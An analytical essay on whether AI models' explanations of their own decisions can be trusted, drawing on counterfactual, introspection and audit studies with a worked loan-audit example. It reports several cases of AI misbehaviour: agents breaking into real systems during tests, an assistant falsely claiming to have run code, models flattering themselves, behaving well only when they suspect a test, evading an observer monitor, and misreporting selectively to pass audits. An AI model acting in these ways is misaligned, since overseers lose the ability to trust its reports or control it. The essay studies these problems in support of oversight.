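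| Useful to an overseer before the system acts | Yes, if the simulation is realistic and leaves time to step in | A little, as a reason to look closer | Yes for a single decision, less so for a long task in realistic surroundings |
| Able to support an accident investigation | Yes, if the robot stored its predictions at the time | Weakly, because an answer given afterwards is a new output and not a record | Fairly well, if investigators have the same version of the model and its full input |
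| Reliable when the system might gain by misreporting | Yes for a hand-written simulator, unknown for a learned one | No | Better, if an outsider writes the query and the copy does not recognise a test |

Robot simulation gives the most accurate explanations of the three methods, but the evidence comes from small robots running hand-written code, and the robots that most need explaining are those that learn. Querying a copy of a model is more accurate than self-prediction because it shows what the copy actually does. Self-prediction is the easiest method to use but also the least trustworthy, so most of the relevant evidence concerns how often it is right.

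### Are a model's counterfactuals true?

The CJEU suggested that a court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A language model can write such an explanation in seconds, but it helps a refused applicant only if its counterfactual is valid (the change would reverse the decision) and fairly close to minimal (the change is not much larger than necessary).

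Suppose a model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would approve her at £38,000. If the model's explanation is that £500,000 would have been enough, it is valid but useless. An explanation that gives £31,000 looks helpful, but it is false, and she may get a small raise, reapply and be rejected again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models for both properties. They built three simplified tables, about personal income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four facts per case. Each table contained every possible combination of its facts, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could give a model every case and find exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the model to alter a case to reverse its decision, and gave it the altered case in a fresh conversation.

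| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (income table) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly the smallest valid change (all three tables) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

The models could propose changes that were valid or minimal, but not reliably both. When the researchers didn't ask OpenAI's o3 to keep the change small, its proposals were always valid. But in 46% of the cases where it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only around 40% of o3's proposals were valid.

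Mayne and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the failed counterfactuals. The models' decisions were fairly stable, since 91.4% of one model's failed counterfactuals on the income table still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question. The better models could also measure how far apart two cases were, and o3 picked the nearest of four cases every time.

The more likely problem is that the models did not try to predict themselves. The researchers read 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found that it treated the question as being about another model, whose decisions it could not check. When they told it to predict its own decisions step by step, its validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. A model may therefore give a counterfactual without simulating itself, even if its answer begins "I would have".

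The tables were toy examples, so the results probably overstate the models' ability. A real loan application has many more facts, which makes the smallest change harder to find.

### Do later studies give a better picture?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short arguments just enough to change the label that the model had given them. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in how often the edits changed the label.

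A model needs little self-knowledge to succeed at this task, since most readers could guess that changing "terrible" to "great" would make a review positive. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close the edited text stayed to the original, which they acknowledge does not show that the edit was the smallest possible. Mayne and colleagues, who could identify the smallest change, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

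Kalyvas and colleagues prompted some models to identify the key reasons for their decision first and then edit those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and agreed better with the passages that people had marked as important, but they often became less faithful. *Mind the Gap* similarly reports that in three other tasks, models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' reasoning. A bank that tested its refusal letters on customers could therefore easily choose the version that reads best, even if it is wrong most often.

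Mayne himself has since helped to make a more favourable case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. An observer, itself a language model, saw one decision about, say, a patient's heart disease and then guessed the decision for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

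gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped 2 to 4 points more than one written by a different model that had made the same decision.

So the explanations carry information, some of which may come from the model's knowledge of itself. But between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between four men dying if a car went straight on and four women dying if it swerved. It chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An applicant who received an explanation like that would have no reason to suspect that sex had mattered.

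People can use such explanations too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed volunteers a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to guess its answer to a variation. The volunteers guessed better when they also saw the model's explanation. This is decent evidence that ordinary people understand a model's explanations of itself, but weaker evidence that a refused applicant would learn what she needs, because the study used questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that readers can answer themselves.

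### Why not simply rerun the model?

An auditor who doubts a model's prediction of how it would answer an altered input will check by giving it that input, and then she no longer needs the prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in *Would this change your answer?*, even though they trained models to make such predictions. They consider the task useful only for measuring and improving methods for cases that nobody can check.

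Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers and uses reruns to find the cause. An AI agent edits the prompt and runs the model again until it finds what made the difference. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors. A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars.

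For a decision based on a short list of facts, the objection seems to me right in substance, but it needs a limit.

A lender whose model uses forty yes-or-no facts can test changing each fact on its own in 40 runs. Testing every pair takes another 780 runs, and every group of three another 9,880, which is still practical for one applicant but slow for thousands.

Self-reports can help auditors choose which changes to the input to try, particularly when the input is free text with no list of facts to work through. CHIVE found a model that turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". Few auditors would have thought to test that phrase. A wrong suggestion wastes only a few runs, so a model that named the right phrase one time in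 three would still save a good deal of searching.

However, the suggestion does not have to come from the model under audit; in the comedy case, an outside agent found the phrase. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effect of an edit on their own behaviour, the models became only about as accurate as a stronger outside model that had just read the conversation. A different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign of privileged access. Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour had mixed results, and the explanations misled the strongest readers.

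Somebody also has to summarise the reruns, because an applicant does not want the results of 800 experiments. A model could tell her in two sentences that her debt mattered most and that no change to her district would have reversed the decision. An auditor can check that summary against the results. But summarising a record needs no introspection, and an outsider may do it better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in other situations. A separate model that read the same record made better predictions.

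The objection is weakest when nobody can rerun the situation. An auditor can edit a loan application, but she can't recreate the scene in which a care robot failed to notice a patient on the floor. Some causes are also hard to isolate by editing the input. If a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't write this down, there may be no single phrase in the prompt that caused the suspicion.

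### What would help after an accident?

A stored simulation, like those that RISK records, is valuable after an accident because investigators cannot recreate it once people and furniture have moved. The robot has to make the recording at the time, so investigators will have one only if the manufacturer added the feature before the accident.

Investigations of AI agents usually start from transcripts. Anthropic's did after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An automatic scan found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The immediate cause was clear without introspection. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

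Establishing what an agent took to be real is much harder. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI as uncertain about when the agent in AISI's tests understood that its actions had real effects, and how far it believed the scenario was fictional. What the agent believed could matter a great deal to a court or a developer.

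Asking the agent afterwards would not settle why it attacked, because a model can give a plausible but wrong account of an earlier run. Investigators could learn more by replaying the scenario with one detail changed, such as a clearer sign that the target was real, and seeing whether the agent still attacked. They would need the same model and the full scenario. Replaying the scenario would be harder if the agent had spent a week on the open internet, because the websites it visited would have changed.

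### An audit of 100 refusals

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. For each refused applicant, the model predicts one change that would have led it to approve the loan. An auditor picks 100 refused applicants at random and reruns the model with the predicted change for each. The model approves 70 of them.

The confirmed share is 0.70. Its standard error, which measures how much the share would vary from one random sample to another, is:

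√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the model's claims are right for about 61% to 79% of the applicants it refuses. If the bank had sent 10,000 such letters without checking them, between about 2,100 and 3,900 would have been false.

The bank therefore should not send the letters unchecked. Before each letter goes out, it can rerun the model with the suggested change and search for another if that one fails. The letters would then be accurate about what would have changed the decision, though that accuracy would come from the reruns.

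The 70 confirmed changes might include absurdly large ones, like the £500,000 salary, so the auditor should also try smaller versions of each. The model's decisions may also vary from run to run. If it approves 10 of the 100 applicants when she resubmits their applications unchanged, some of the 70 approvals are probably due to chance.

The audit also would not show that the model has special knowledge of itself. The auditor could ask an unrelated model to name changes for the same 100 people. If 67 of those changes worked, general knowledge of lending would be enough to explain most of the first model's success. A sample of this size would be too small to detect the advantage of 2 to 4 points that Mayne and colleagues found on their own measure. Narrowing the confidence interval to 3 points either way would take about 900 applicants.

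The result also applies only to this version of the model and to applicants like these. If the bank retrains the model or starts lending to students, the auditor has to begin again.

### Why a confirmed change may not be the cause

Even if all 100 changes had worked, the auditor would know 100 changes that would have reversed the model's decisions, but might still not know why the model made those decisions.

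Suppose the model effectively scores each applicant, approves those with at least 60 points, and deducts 20 points for living in a certain district. An applicant from that district scores 55. The model's explanation is that a slightly higher income, worth another 5 points, would have been enough, and rerunning the model with that income confirms this. But she would have scored 75 without the deduction, so her district hurt her score far more than her income did. The explanation is true but omits the deduction, which is the fact most relevant to a discrimination claim.

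Reruns can also make an explanation look wrong when it cites a sufficient reason for the decision. Suppose the model refuses anyone with large debts and anyone who has recently missed a payment, and an applicant has done both. If the model cites her debts, a rerun with smaller debts still ends in refusal because of the missed payment. The auditor would count this as a failure. The explanation does fail as a counterfactual, but her debts alone were enough for a refusal. Some of the 30 failures in the audit could be like this.

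A correct prediction can also come from a process unrelated to the decision. A model might cite debt because articles about lending usually do, and be right because this bank's model happens to use debt in its decisions. Researchers have to examine the inside of the network to connect a report with the decision.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a small model to say whether removing a hint would change its answer to a quiz question. The training examples came from the model's earlier behaviour, and a penalty kept its behaviour from drifting far during training, though it still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had only seen examples of the old. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised its training examples.

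They then used activation patching to see which places in the network affected the answer and which affected the explanation. Places with a strong effect on one tended to have a strong effect on the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. Some overlap is expected because the network has to read the same question for both, but the difference suggests that training with the penalty linked the explanation to the parts of the network that produce the answer.

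This is the best evidence so far that a self-report can correctly describe a model's procedure and not just the results. However, it comes from one small model tested with planted hints, and running the same test for a bank's customers would require access to the network. A confirmed counterfactual is often enough for an applicant deciding what to do next, but it is at best a starting point for an auditor looking for discrimination.

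### When the system might gain by misreporting

If training rewards answers that people like, a model may learn to give a flattering account of itself, even without any intent to deceive. Blandfort and Pawar measured this in 12 models by asking each how often it would behave in certain ways in various situations, then comparing its answers with what it did. Their nine sets of tests covered behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, misusing tools and lying under pressure.

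The models' descriptions of themselves were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so an overseer would have learned at least as much by asking about AI agents in general. The one clear difference was that the models' estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

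Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The difference matters because better training might correct ignorance but could teach a deceptive model to deceive more skilfully. Mayne and colleagues' more favourable results do not resolve this problem, since they come from situations in which the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. They too regard situations in which models do have such a reason as an important open question.

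One proposal is to separate the part of a model that reports from the part that acts. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant that talks to users, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant, including what the assistant would do if the prompt were different. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code.

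The researchers measured how well each method tells misconduct from innocent behaviour. A score of 1 means the method always rates a case of misconduct as more suspicious than an innocent one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer within the model | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

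The last row suggests that sharing a network with the assistant gives the observer an advantage, which conflicts with Karvonen and colleagues' finding of no privileged access. The two studies used different tasks and models, and it is too early to say which result is more typical. When the observer reasoned in writing before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that also reasoned in writing first.

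Sharing a network with the assistant is also a weakness of the observer, because a fault in the assistant could plausibly spread to it. Training the observer did change how the assistant behaved. The researchers did not test the observer on models with hidden objectives, which would worry a safety body most. They also advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

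Audits protect less well against a system that misreports selectively. If a model misreported one decision in a hundred, a random sample of 100 decisions would contain no false accounts about 37% of the time. A model that misreported only when the stakes were high could also pass an audit of routine loans. Auditors should therefore sample high-stakes decisions more heavily. When a copy of the model is queried, auditors should write the queries themselves so that the model cannot leave out awkward facts.

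The company that runs the system may gain more from a misleading report than the system does. If several explanations would all pass a check that reruns the model, the company can report the least embarrassing one. To prevent this, a regulator needs the right to choose the questions and to run the model itself.
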